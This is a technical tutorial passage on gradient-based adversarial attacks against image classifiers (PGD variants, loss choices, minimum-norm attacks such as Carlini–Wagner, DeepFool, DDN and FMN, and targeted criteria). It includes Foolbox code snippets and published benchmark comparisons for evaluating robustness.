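attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD(rel_stepsize=0.1, steps=100).repeat(10)
_, _, success = attack(fmodel, images, criterion, epsilons=budgets)

print(1 - success.float().mean(dim=-1))
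```

If 20 runs give a clearly lower robust accuracy than 10, then 10 were not enough. If the accuracy stays the same, the attack may have converged, or it may be failing in the same way every time, as it does when the gradient is zero.

### Momentum and Adam

Plain PGD forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken the step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced a variant, MI-FGSM, that keeps a running sum m:

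m_(t+1) = μ · m_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_(t+1) = P(x_t + α · sign(m_(t+1)))

Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of absolute gradient entries, gives each gradient the same weight in the sum, and μ sets how much of the old sum is kept. With μ = 1, a pixel whose normalised gradient has been +1 for two steps and then turns to −1 still has a sum of +1, so it keeps moving up for one more step. This can carry the attack across a shallow dip in the loss. The method won both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 conference, but it was designed mainly to produce adversarial examples that also fool models whose gradients the attacker can't see, so those wins are not strong evidence that momentum gives better robustness measurements.

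Adam, an optimiser that is common in training, keeps two running averages for each pixel, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second:

step = α · average(g) / √average(g²)

If a pixel's gradient stays constant, the ratio is 1 or −1 and the pixel moves by α, just as in ordinary PGD. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the first average shrinks towards zero and so does the step. With Adam, the pixel that bounced between 0.02 and 0.04 would therefore move in smaller steps.

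Foolbox has not always supported both variants. Versions before the 2020 rewrite included a momentum attack, and the release notes for version 2.3.0, reproduced by the package tracker PyUp, mention an Adam form of PGD. The rewrite left both out. `AdamPGD` returned in version 3.3.2, in March 2022, and momentum only in version 3.3.4, as MI-FGSM. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages, version 3.3.3 fixed a bug in which the AdamPGD attacks "actually didn't use the Adam optimizer". Any comparison of PGD with AdamPGD in version 3.3.2 that found no benefit is therefore worth rerunning.

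### Auto-PGD

The right step size depends on the model, and someone testing a new defence doesn't know it in advance. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes from 0.01ε to 2ε. The loss generally levelled off after a few steps. It kept rising for longer only at very small step sizes, and it ended no higher there. Running an attack for 1,000 steps is therefore poor evidence that it was strong.

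Their Auto-PGD (APGD) chooses the step size η during the run. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in a quarter of the previous move:

z = P(x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t)))

x_(t+1) = P(x_t + 0.75 · (z − x_t) + 0.25 · (x_t − x_(t−1)))

The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget. At certain checkpoints, APGD halves it if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
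- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on, and for 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, the step size stays at 2ε only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. If it is halved at all eight checkpoints, it ends at ε/128. A run with more iterations spends more of them on large steps, so the user has to choose only the number of iterations.

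Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the other 11, a constant step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models' gradients were misleading and that such large steps worked as a kind of random search.

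Foolbox does not list APGD among its attacks. APGD is best known as part of the AutoAttack suite, which a later section covers. The closest substitute within Foolbox is to run PGD at several step sizes and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

### The choice of loss

FGSM, BIM and PGD in Foolbox have no setting for the loss. SecML's wrapper for BIM labels it as cross-entropy, −log p_y, the usual choice for all three. The gradient of this loss is

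∇L = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, with the sum over all wrong classes i,

where z are the logits and p the probabilities. When the model is very sure of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero. In exact arithmetic this would not matter to an attack that uses only signs. Computers usually work in single precision, though, which keeps about seven significant digits.

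Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 50 leaves its predictions unchanged but increases the gap between "cat" and "dog" from 0.4 to 20. The probability of "dog" is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and that of "cat" rounds to exactly 1, so the first term of the gradient disappears. Only the tiny "dog" term remains, and its signs make the attack raise both pixels when it should lower the first. A step of 0.1 in this direction widens the gap from 20 to 25, moving the attack away from the boundary.

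If the logits grow by another factor of 10, the gap is 200. The probability of "dog" should be about 10⁻⁸⁷, but the smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. Every entry of the gradient is then exactly zero, and so is its sign. BIM returns the original image, and PGD returns its random starting point. Even with ten thousand restarts, PGD would only test random noise. The scaled model makes the same predictions as the original and is exactly as easy to fool, but its measured robust accuracy may be close to its clean accuracy.

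Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, and 100 steps of PGD barely lowered its accuracy. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness. Foolbox users can do the same by adding a final layer that divides the logits by 10 or 100. This leaves every prediction unchanged, so any drop in robust accuracy means the original measurement overestimated robustness.

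The logit difference, also called the margin or Carlini–Wagner loss, skips the softmax:

L = (largest logit among the wrong classes) − z_y

The gradient of this loss does not shrink as the model becomes more certain. The sign of the loss also shows whether the attack has succeeded, because the loss is negative for every correct prediction and zero or above for every error, counting ties as errors (*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, 2025). Cross-entropy has no such threshold, and with three or more classes it can reach its maximum at an input the model still classifies correctly.

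*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a linear classifier, the input (0, −1) and an L2 budget of 0.8. Logits of −x₂, x₁ and −x₁ reproduce it. At the input, the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The perturbation (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy. It reduces the first logit to 0.2 and leaves the others at 0, so the model still predicts the correct class. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives the highest logit difference. It changes the logits to 0.43, 0.57 and −0.57, so the model predicts the second class. Cross-entropy is higher for the first perturbation because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, which is 38% for the first and 40% for the second. The first perturbation lowers that probability more, but splits the difference between the other two classes, so neither overtakes the correct one. More steps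 or restarts don't fix this, because the attack has already maximized cross-entropy, which is the wrong function to maximize here.

Croce and Hein proposed a third loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 20, 0 and −5, with the first class correct, DLR is −20/25 = −0.8. For 200, 0 and −50 it is still −0.8, whereas the logit difference goes from −20 to −200. For a model with only two classes DLR does not exist. In the comparison on 43 models, robust accuracy averaged as follows:

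| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowers average robust accuracy by four to five points, and replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by one to two. Some attacks failed much more severely on individual models. On one model in the wider tests, APGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy 89 points above that of the most successful attack. The logit-difference loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. For models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

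Newer models have changed this ranking. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 of the most robust public models with a loss they call the probability margin, which is the largest wrong probability minus p_y. Its gradient mixes two aims, lowering the correct class and raising the strongest rival, and weights each by the current probability of the class concerned. These are some of their robust accuracies under 100 steps of PGD, at L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet:

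| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit difference | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked CIFAR-10 model | 73.98% | 72.03% | 71.94% | 71.76% |
| Top-ranked CIFAR-100 model | 48.19% | 43.93% | 43.90% | 43.66% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.47% | 59.80% | 59.31% | 57.97% |
| "Mixing", ImageNet | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% |

The probability margin gave the lowest measured robustness on all 29 models. It beat the best other loss by less than one point on CIFAR and by 0.6 to 1.6 points on ImageNet. DLR beat cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR models but did worse on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models, so it is not a safe default either. The choice of loss also affects comparisons between models. "Mixing" leads Swin-L by 8.1 points under cross-entropy but by 1.2 under the probability margin.

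The step rule mattered much less on these models. With either cross-entropy or the probability margin as the loss, switching from PGD to APGD changed robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every model. Xie and colleagues' two-stage method, the probability margin attack, had a larger effect, lowering Swin-L's robust accuracy from 57.97% to 57.35%. For the first 25 of 100 steps, it uses only one term of the loss, either raising the highest wrong-class probability or lowering the correct-class probability. The remaining steps use the full loss. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls to almost zero along a cosine curve.

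Like cross-entropy, the probability margin uses the softmax, so its single-precision gradient is also exactly zero at a logit gap of 200. The 29 models were all adversarially trained, and the attack's success on them does not guarantee that it would work on a defence with very large logits. For an unfamiliar model, it makes sense to rescale the logits before trying more than one loss.

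## Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

A fixed-budget attack tests one distance at a time, whereas a minimum-norm attack tries to find ρ(x) directly. It minimises the distance ‖d‖ while requiring that the model misclassifies x + d and that every pixel value stays within its range.

Gradient descent can't directly find the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Minimising the distance alone leads back to the original image, which the model classifies correctly, and the misclassification condition, as before, has no useful gradient. PGD can enforce its budget by projection, but a simple projection can't enforce a condition on the model's prediction (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*). The problem is also NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, so no known method solves it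 efficiently in general (Croce and Hein, 2019, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*).

The attacks below solve easier problems in its place. Most of them use the logit gap:

G(x) = z_y − (largest logit among the wrong classes)

G is the logit-difference loss from the previous section with its sign reversed. It is positive when the model classifies the input correctly and zero on the decision boundary, the surface where the correct class ties with another. For the toy classifier at (0.5, 0.6), G is 0.4, and the nearest point on the boundary is 0.179 away in L2 distance.

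### Penalty methods

Szegedy and colleagues turned the condition into a second term of the function to minimise:

minimise c · ‖d‖ + loss(x + d, t), with pixel values in range

Here t is a chosen wrong class, and the loss is low when the model returns t. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the prediction unchanged, while a small c allows a larger perturbation than necessary, so Szegedy and colleagues repeated the optimisation for different values of c. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients, and the attack is named after it. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, without separate local minima), but neural network losses are not, so the result is an approximation. Foolbox 3 does not list this attack.

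Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty but changed the loss and the optimiser. In its non-targeted form, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖d‖₂² + c · max(G(x + d), 0)

The constant now multiplies the classification term, so a larger c favours misclassification. Once the model misclassifies the input, that term is zero and only the distance affects the loss. On the toy classifier, any c below 0.16 puts the minimum at d = (−c, c/2), short of the boundary. For example, with c = 0.1 the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.05) and the model still returns "cat". When c is 0.16 or more, the minimum is at (−0.16, 0.08), the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary.

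On a deep network, if c is too large, the first steps follow the classification term almost alone and may cross the boundary far from its nearest point. The best value also differs from image to image. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, and adversarially trained models often needed higher ones. The attack therefore searches for c separately for each image and runs a complete optimisation for every value it tries. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that succeeds. In their MNIST tests, the resulting distance was within 5% of that from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

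To keep pixels in range, the attack substitutes a new variable w:

x + d = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value lies between 0 and 1 for any w. The Adam optimiser can therefore update w without clipping, which would interfere with its running averages.

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven classification terms. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 distance was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit gap, although both succeeded on every image. They attribute the difference to the cross-entropy gradient, which averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large at the end.

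An attack that minimises distance tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where rounding pixels to 8-bit values can undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner round their results and, if the misclassification is lost, restore it by changing one pixel at a time. Checking that results hold for real image files requires at least running the model again after rounding.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added a penalty on the L1 distance. The name stands for elastic-net attack, after the statistical term for a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties:

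minimise c · max(G(x + d), 0) + β · ‖d‖₁ + ‖d‖₂²

With β = 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner problem. The L1 penalty isn't differentiable at zero, so neither ordinary gradient steps nor the tanh substitution suits it. When Chen and colleagues tried the substitution, changing β had little effect on the results. EAD instead takes a gradient step on the other two terms, then moves each pixel's change towards zero by β, setting it to zero if its magnitude is less than β. With β = 0.01, Foolbox's default, changes of 0.03, −0.004 and 0.012 become 0.02, 0 and 0.002. Repeating these steps leaves many pixels the same as in the original image.

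Of the successful images found in a run, Foolbox's EAD by default keeps the one with the smallest mixed L1 and L2 penalty, which may not have the smallest L1 distance. When measuring L1 robustness, setting `decision_rule="L1"` makes the attack keep the image with the smallest L1 distance instead.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear around the current image. The boundary with each wrong class k is then flat, and its L2 distance has an exact formula:

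distance to class k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖v_k‖₂, where v_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y

DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and steps straight to its boundary:

d = (z_y − z_k) / ‖v_k‖₂² · v_k

Suppose the toy classifier has a third class, "fox", whose logit is 3.3 − 3x₂. At (0.5, 0.6), the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 2.1, 1.7 and 1.5. For "dog", the gap is 0.4 and v is (−2, 1), with length 2.236, so the distance is 0.179. For "fox", the gap is 0.6 and v is (−3, −4), with length 5, so the distance is 0.12. The boundary with "fox" is closer even though "dog" has the higher logit. The step is 0.6/25 × (−3, −4) = (−0.072, −0.096), after which "cat" and "fox" tie at 1.788. DeepFool then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to get past the tie, and the model returns "fox".

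For a linear model, this step is the smallest perturbation, apart from the 2% overshoot. For a deep network, the flat boundary is only an estimate, so DeepFool recomputes the logits and gradients at the new point and steps again until the class changes. To calculate the distance, the L-infinity version divides by the sum of the absolute values of v's entries instead of v's length. By default, Foolbox computes gradients for only the ten most likely classes, because computing them for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every step would be slow.

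DeepFool can miss the smallest perturbation because each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, which may not be the one nearest to the original image. It also stops as soon as the image is misclassified, without trying to shorten the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

### Changing the budget after every step

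Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), avoids the search for c by running something close to PGD with a budget that keeps changing. It starts with ε = 1 and repeats three operations:

1. Add a step along the cross-entropy gradient, scaled to a set length, to the perturbation.
2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image is adversarial, and by 1.05 if it is not.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε exactly, and clip the pixels to their range.

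On the toy classifier, the original image is not adversarial, so ε first rises to 1.05. After 34 reductions it is 0.184, and the next reduction brings it to 0.174, which is too small to reach the boundary. From there ε alternately rises and falls, and each pair of moves shrinks it by 0.25%, because 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. After 55 steps, the attack has found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1790, within 0.1% of the true minimum.

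Rony and colleagues chose the 5% factor so that 100 reductions would bring ε down to about 0.006, or 1.5 brightness steps. At that size, rounding can leave a single pixel changed by one step, the smallest perturbation an 8-bit image allows.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. Until their attack, FMN, has found a first adversarial example, it sets the budget by a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary:

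ε = ‖d‖ + G(x + d) / ‖∇G(x + d)‖

For an L2 attack, the denominator is the gradient's Euclidean length. For L-infinity it is the sum of the absolute entries, and for L1 it is the largest absolute entry. At the toy classifier's starting point, the resulting perturbation sizes are 0.4/2.236 = 0.179 for L2, 0.4/3 = 0.133 for L-infinity and 0.4/2 = 0.2 for L1, which are the exact minima. DDN needed 35 changes of ε to get that close to the L2 minimum.

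Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it shrinks ε after a success and enlarges it after a failure, as DDN does, but the percentage by which ε changes falls towards zero during the run, so the oscillation dies out. FMN follows the gradient of the logit gap, which weakens less than the cross-entropy gradient when the model is very confident. It also leaves a perturbation unchanged if it already fits within ε, whereas DDN stretches it to length ε. Pintor and colleagues found that this stretching is a particular problem for sparse perturbations, because it hinders the search for a good direction. For L0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the others to zero.

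### Following the boundary from the other side

All the attacks so far normally start at or near the original image. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, proposed starting from an image that the model already puts in another class. Their own experiments used the closest such image from the dataset. Up to ten rounds of bisection between this image and the original locate a point x̃ on the boundary, and the Brendel–Bethge attack then moves along the boundary towards the original. Each move δ solves a small optimisation problem:

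minimise ‖x − x̃ − δ‖, such that

- the new point x̃ + δ has valid pixel values,
- ∇G(x̃) · δ = −G(x̃), which puts the new point on the boundary if the boundary is flat, and
- the move is no longer than a set limit, because the flat estimate is reliable only nearby.

Suppose the attack on the two-class toy model starts at (0.2, 0.5), which the model classifies as "dog". The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (0.26, 0.52), 0.253 from the original. The attack then moves along the boundary to (0.34, 0.68), 0.179 from the original, in a single move if the limit allows it.

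Working near the decision boundary helps when a model's gradients are useless around the original image, as they can be when a defence flattens the loss there. An attack that starts in the flat region may never leave it, whereas near the boundary two classes are almost tied and the gradient is more likely to be informative. However, the attack needs a misclassified starting image and takes extra computation to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

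Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) is a relative of DeepFool that also stays near the boundary. At each step it linearises the boundary, projects both the current point and the original image onto it, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, usually overshooting a little. The second projection pulls the search towards the original, which DeepFool doesn't do. Each time FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there. Multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't affect FAB, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that can stop cross-entropy PGD. Foolbox does not include FAB.

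### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one

Running any fixed-budget attack at several budgets and recording the smallest budget that succeeds gives an estimate of the smallest distance. The search method affects both the amount of computation and the estimate, and it has changed between Foolbox versions.

FGSM, BIM and PGD are different procedures in different versions of Foolbox. According to the documentation for version 2.3.0, FGSM computes the gradient's signs and then tries up to 1,000 step sizes between 0 and the full pixel range, in increasing order, until the model misclassifies the input. On the toy classifier, whose L-infinity minimum is 0.1333, it would stop at 0.134. BIM and PGD in that version searched for the budget by bisection, with 20 rounds by default, and scaled the step size with the budget. A user who wanted a single budget had to pass `binary_search=False`.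 In version 3, all three attacks use the budgets the user supplies and do not refine them. Given budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the toy classifier, FGSM fails at the first and succeeds at the second, so the user learns only that the step it needs is between 0.1 and 0.2.

*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, uses a more efficient search. It doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that works, then bisects the interval between them. On the toy classifier, the search would try budgets of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.125, 0.1375, 0.131 and 0.134. These eight runs would locate the minimum to within about 0.003 and, with 40-step PGD, require 320 gradient computations per image.

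Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A perturbation that fits within one budget also fits within any larger one, but some attacks may not find it when given the larger budget. Suppose an FGSM step fools the model only if its size is between 0.02 and 0.04, because the loss falls again at larger sizes. The old Foolbox search would return 0.02. A search that starts at 0.1 and doubles would never find an adversarial example, and a single run of version 3 at a budget of 0.1 would count the image as robust.

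Users of Foolbox 3 can reduce this risk by listing many budgets in increasing order and counting an image as fooled at every budget above the first success:

```python
_, _, success = attack(fmodel, images, criterion, epsilons=budgets)
fooled = success.int().cummax(dim=0).values

print(1 - fooled.float().mean(dim=-1))
```

This is valid because a perturbation of size 0.02 is also within a budget of 0.1. It requires no computation beyond the runs themselves and can only lower the measured robust accuracy.

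### What the extra steps buy

By default, Foolbox allows Carlini–Wagner up to 90,000 steps and DDN only 100. Carlini–Wagner seldom uses all of them, because a round can stop early. In Rony and colleagues' tests on an undefended MNIST model, Carlini–Wagner computed an average of 54,007 gradients and took 857 seconds for 1,000 images, while DDN computed 100 gradients and took 1.5 seconds.

The attacks also differ in how long each step takes. A DeepFool step needs gradients for up to ten classes. Pintor and colleagues measured the time per model query on one CIFAR-10 model. Among the L2 attacks, DDN, FMN, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge took 24 to 27 milliseconds, while FAB took 84. For L-infinity, Brendel–Bethge took 61 milliseconds and FMN took 25.

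The median L2 distances below come from Rony and colleagues' tests on undefended models. A smaller distance means a stronger attack, and a failed attack counts as the distance to a uniform grey image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 1.412 | 0.145 | 0.398 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1 × 100 steps | 1.641 | 0.162 | 0.959 |
| DeepFool, up to 100 steps | 2.291 | 0.150 | 0.266 |
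| DDN, 100 steps | 1.451 | 0.133 | 0.323 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.434 | 0.132 | 0.319 |

On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner finds distances 3% smaller than 100-step DDN does, but it computes 540 times as many gradients. On the other two datasets, DDN is faster and also finds smaller distances. Running Carlini–Wagner for a single round of 100 steps more than doubles its distance on ImageNet. Reducing each round to 1,000 steps is safer, since Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 5% of its best result by then in 92% of cases.

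DeepFool has the smallest median perturbation on ImageNet and by far the largest on MNIST, where it failed on a quarter of the images. It did worse still on defended models. Rony and colleagues compared their own MNIST model, trained on DDN examples, with one that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on L-infinity attacks. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the models looked equally good under DeepFool, with robust accuracies of 92.7% for Rony's model and 93.1% for Madry's. When Rony and colleagues kept the smallest perturbation from DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN for each image, the accuracies were 87.2% and 67.3%, a difference of about 20 points.

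### The comparisons of 2019 and 2021

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks on six models, using 1,000 images per model. They tried up to 96 settings for each of the other attacks, with five repetitions, and kept the best result for each image. The table gives median L2 distances and robust accuracies at one L-infinity budget per model. They chose each budget so that the strongest attack would leave roughly half the images correctly classified.

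| Model | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | DDN, L2 | Brendel–Bethge, L2 | L-infinity budget | PGD | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry's adversarial training | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 60.1% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 | 0.15 | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Madry's adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
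| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 37.0% |

The attacks find perturbations of nearly the same median size on the distilled model (a network trained on another network's softened probabilities) and on the CIFAR-10 model. On Madry's MNIST model, the median for Carlini–Wagner is almost three times that for Brendel–Bethge. The differences are larger for L1, where the median for EAD on the same MNIST model is about five times that for Brendel–Bethge.

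The new attack was also less sensitive to its main setting than Carlini–Wagner was. Changing the limit on the length of a move by a factor of 100 worsened the new attack's results by less than 15%, while changing Carlini–Wagner's step size by a factor of 10 worsened Carlini–Wagner's results by almost 50%.

Two years later, Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other attacks on seven models, at about 1,000 model queries per run. They reported the results both with the best settings for each image and with one setting for all images. These are the median distances for Madry's MNIST model:

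| Distance | Settings | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FAB | Brendel–Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Best per image | – | – | – | 8 | 9 |
| L0 | Same for all | – | – | – | 152 | 33 |
| L1 | Best per image | – | – | 3.08 | 5.81 | 2.95 |
| L1 | Same for all | – | – | 225.7 | 49.83 | 4.18 |
| L2 | Best per image | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| L2 | Same for all | 5.15 | 2.01 | 1.59 | 1.82 | 1.42 |
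| L-infinity | Best per image | – | – | 0.337 | 0.330 | 0.339 |
| L-infinity | Same for all | – | – | 0.365 | 0.336 | 0.357 |

The settings matter more than the choice of attack in several rows. With one setting for all images, the L0 version of Brendel–Bethge needed to change 152 pixels instead of 8. Most people run an attack with one setting, usually the default, so the "same for all" rows are closer to the results they would get. FMN has its clearest advantage in those rows, especially for L1. For L-infinity, Brendel–Bethge was slightly ahead on this model.

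DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN on an MNIST model trained for certified robustness. With the best settings for each image, the median L2 distance was 0.79 for DDN, 0.94 for FMN, 1.61 for Brendel–Bethge and 2.97 for FAB. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN. They also report that FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps, but on Madry's MNIST model the L1 version took 363 queries to get within 10% of its final distance. Foolbox's default of 100 steps is therefore too low for some robust models, and it is worth checking whether 1,000 steps give a clearly smaller distance.

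Both comparisons come from the inventors of the winning attack, and their treatment of Carlini–Wagner shows how much that can matter. Pintor and colleagues gave it 250 steps per round instead of 10,000. Its median L2 distance on Madry's MNIST model was 4.22 in their tests, 3.24 in Brendel and colleagues' tests, and 2.11 in Rony and colleagues' tests, which used the full 9 × 10,000 steps. The test images and other settings may have differed too, but a twofold difference for one attack on what appears to be the same model is larger than many of the reported differences between attacks. *AttackBench* objects more generally that new attacks beat their predecessors in experiments with differing set-ups and numbers of model calls. It tested more than 100 implementations under equal conditions, and very few outperformed all the others.

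These rankings are now out of date. *HO-FMN* (2024) revises FMN by tuning its settings automatically and starting without any limit on the perturbation, so that the attack can search freely in its first steps. For L0, the newer sigma-zero outperforms both Brendel–Bethge and FMN. For robust accuracy at a fixed L-infinity budget, researchers now mostly use Auto-PGD. Of the attacks in these two comparisons, DDN and FMN are still the sensible first choices in Foolbox for L2, and Brendel–Bethge is a slower second check when the model's gradients look unreliable.

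## Asking for one wrong class or for any

Most of the results so far come from non-targeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns one chosen wrong class, t. Within a budget ε, the two objectives are:

non-targeted: find d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε such that the largest logit at x + d is not z_y

targeted: find d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε such that the largest logit at x + d is z_t

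In PGD, switching between them changes only the loss. A non-targeted run raises −log p_y, and a targeted run lowers −log p_t.

The three-class version of the toy classifier correctly returns "cat" at (0.5, 0.6). With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, a non-targeted sign step changes that answer, but a step targeted at "dog" does not. The non-targeted step lowers both values and reaches (0.4, 0.5), where the model returns "fox". The targeted step lowers the first value and raises the second, reaching (0.4, 0.7), where "cat" still leads by 1.9 to 1.8. It fails because the boundary with "dog" is 0.133 away, while the boundary with "fox" is only 0.086 away.

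### Criteria in Foolbox

Version 3 of Foolbox expresses the two objectives as `Misclassification` and `TargetedMisclassification`. Earlier versions offered more choice. Foolbox's documentation for version 2.3.0 lists six criteria:

| Criterion | An input counts as adversarial if |
|---|---|
| `Misclassification` | the model returns any wrong class |
| `TopKMisclassification` | the correct class is not among the k most likely |
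| `OriginalClassProbability` | the correct class has a probability below p |
| `ConfidentMisclassification` | some wrong class has a probability of at least p |
| `TargetClass` | the model returns the target class |
| `TargetClassProbability` | the target class has a probability above p |

The top-k criterion can increase the measured distance considerably. On the toy classifier, plain misclassification requires an L2 change of 0.12. For k = 2, both "dog" and "fox" must overtake "cat", and the nearest point where all three tie is (0.3, 0.6), at a distance of 0.2.

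The probability criteria can be too lenient. The toy model gives the unchanged image probabilities of 0.45 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "fox". With a threshold of 0.5, `OriginalClassProbability` already counts this image as adversarial, although the model classifies it correctly. According to the documentation, this can happen unless the threshold is below one divided by the number of classes. `TargetClassProbability` has a similar problem at thresholds below 0.5. Joining such a criterion to a classification criterion with `&` fixes this, because an input then has to meet both. Comparing new results with old ones requires knowing which criterion the old code used.

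In Foolbox 3, PGD, BIM, Carlini–Wagner, EAD, DDN, FMN and Brendel–Bethge accept a target class, though PGD has done so only since version 3.3.0, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. Brendel–Bethge also needs a starting image that the model already puts in the target class. FGSM, DeepFool, NewtonFool and the virtual adversarial attack can only aim for any wrong class. The documentation's list of attacks doesn't show which ones accept a target, so it's sensible to check with a trial call on the installed version.

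Some early attacks were targeted even when the user had not specified a target class. Rauber and colleagues explain that if the user gave no target, the L-BFGS attack first ran a simple gradient attack and then targeted whatever class that attack had reached. A "non-targeted" L-BFGS distance from 2017 is therefore the distance to that one class, and a different class may have been closer.

A targeted criterion also changes the meaning of Foolbox's success table. An image that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as a failed attack unless its wrong class is the target. For a model with a clean accuracy of 76%, one minus the success rate would therefore be close to 100% at a budget of zero. Getting robust accuracy from a targeted run requires classifying the clipped images again and counting the correct answers.

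### The nearest wrong class sets the non-targeted distance

Let ρ_t(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model return class t. A misclassified input always belongs to some wrong class, so the smallest non-targeted perturbation is the smallest of the targeted ones:

ρ(x) = the minimum of ρ_t(x) over all wrong classes t

With perfect attacks, a model therefore always looks at least as robust to a targeted attack as to a non-targeted one. Suppose an image has distances of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0 to three wrong classes and the budget is 1.0. The non-targeted attack succeeds because 0.8 is within the budget. An attack with a random target succeeds one time in three, and an attack on the hardest class always fails. If every test image had these distances, the three attacks would fail on 0%, 67% and 100% of the images. Minimum-norm versions of the same attacks would find average distances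 of 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0.

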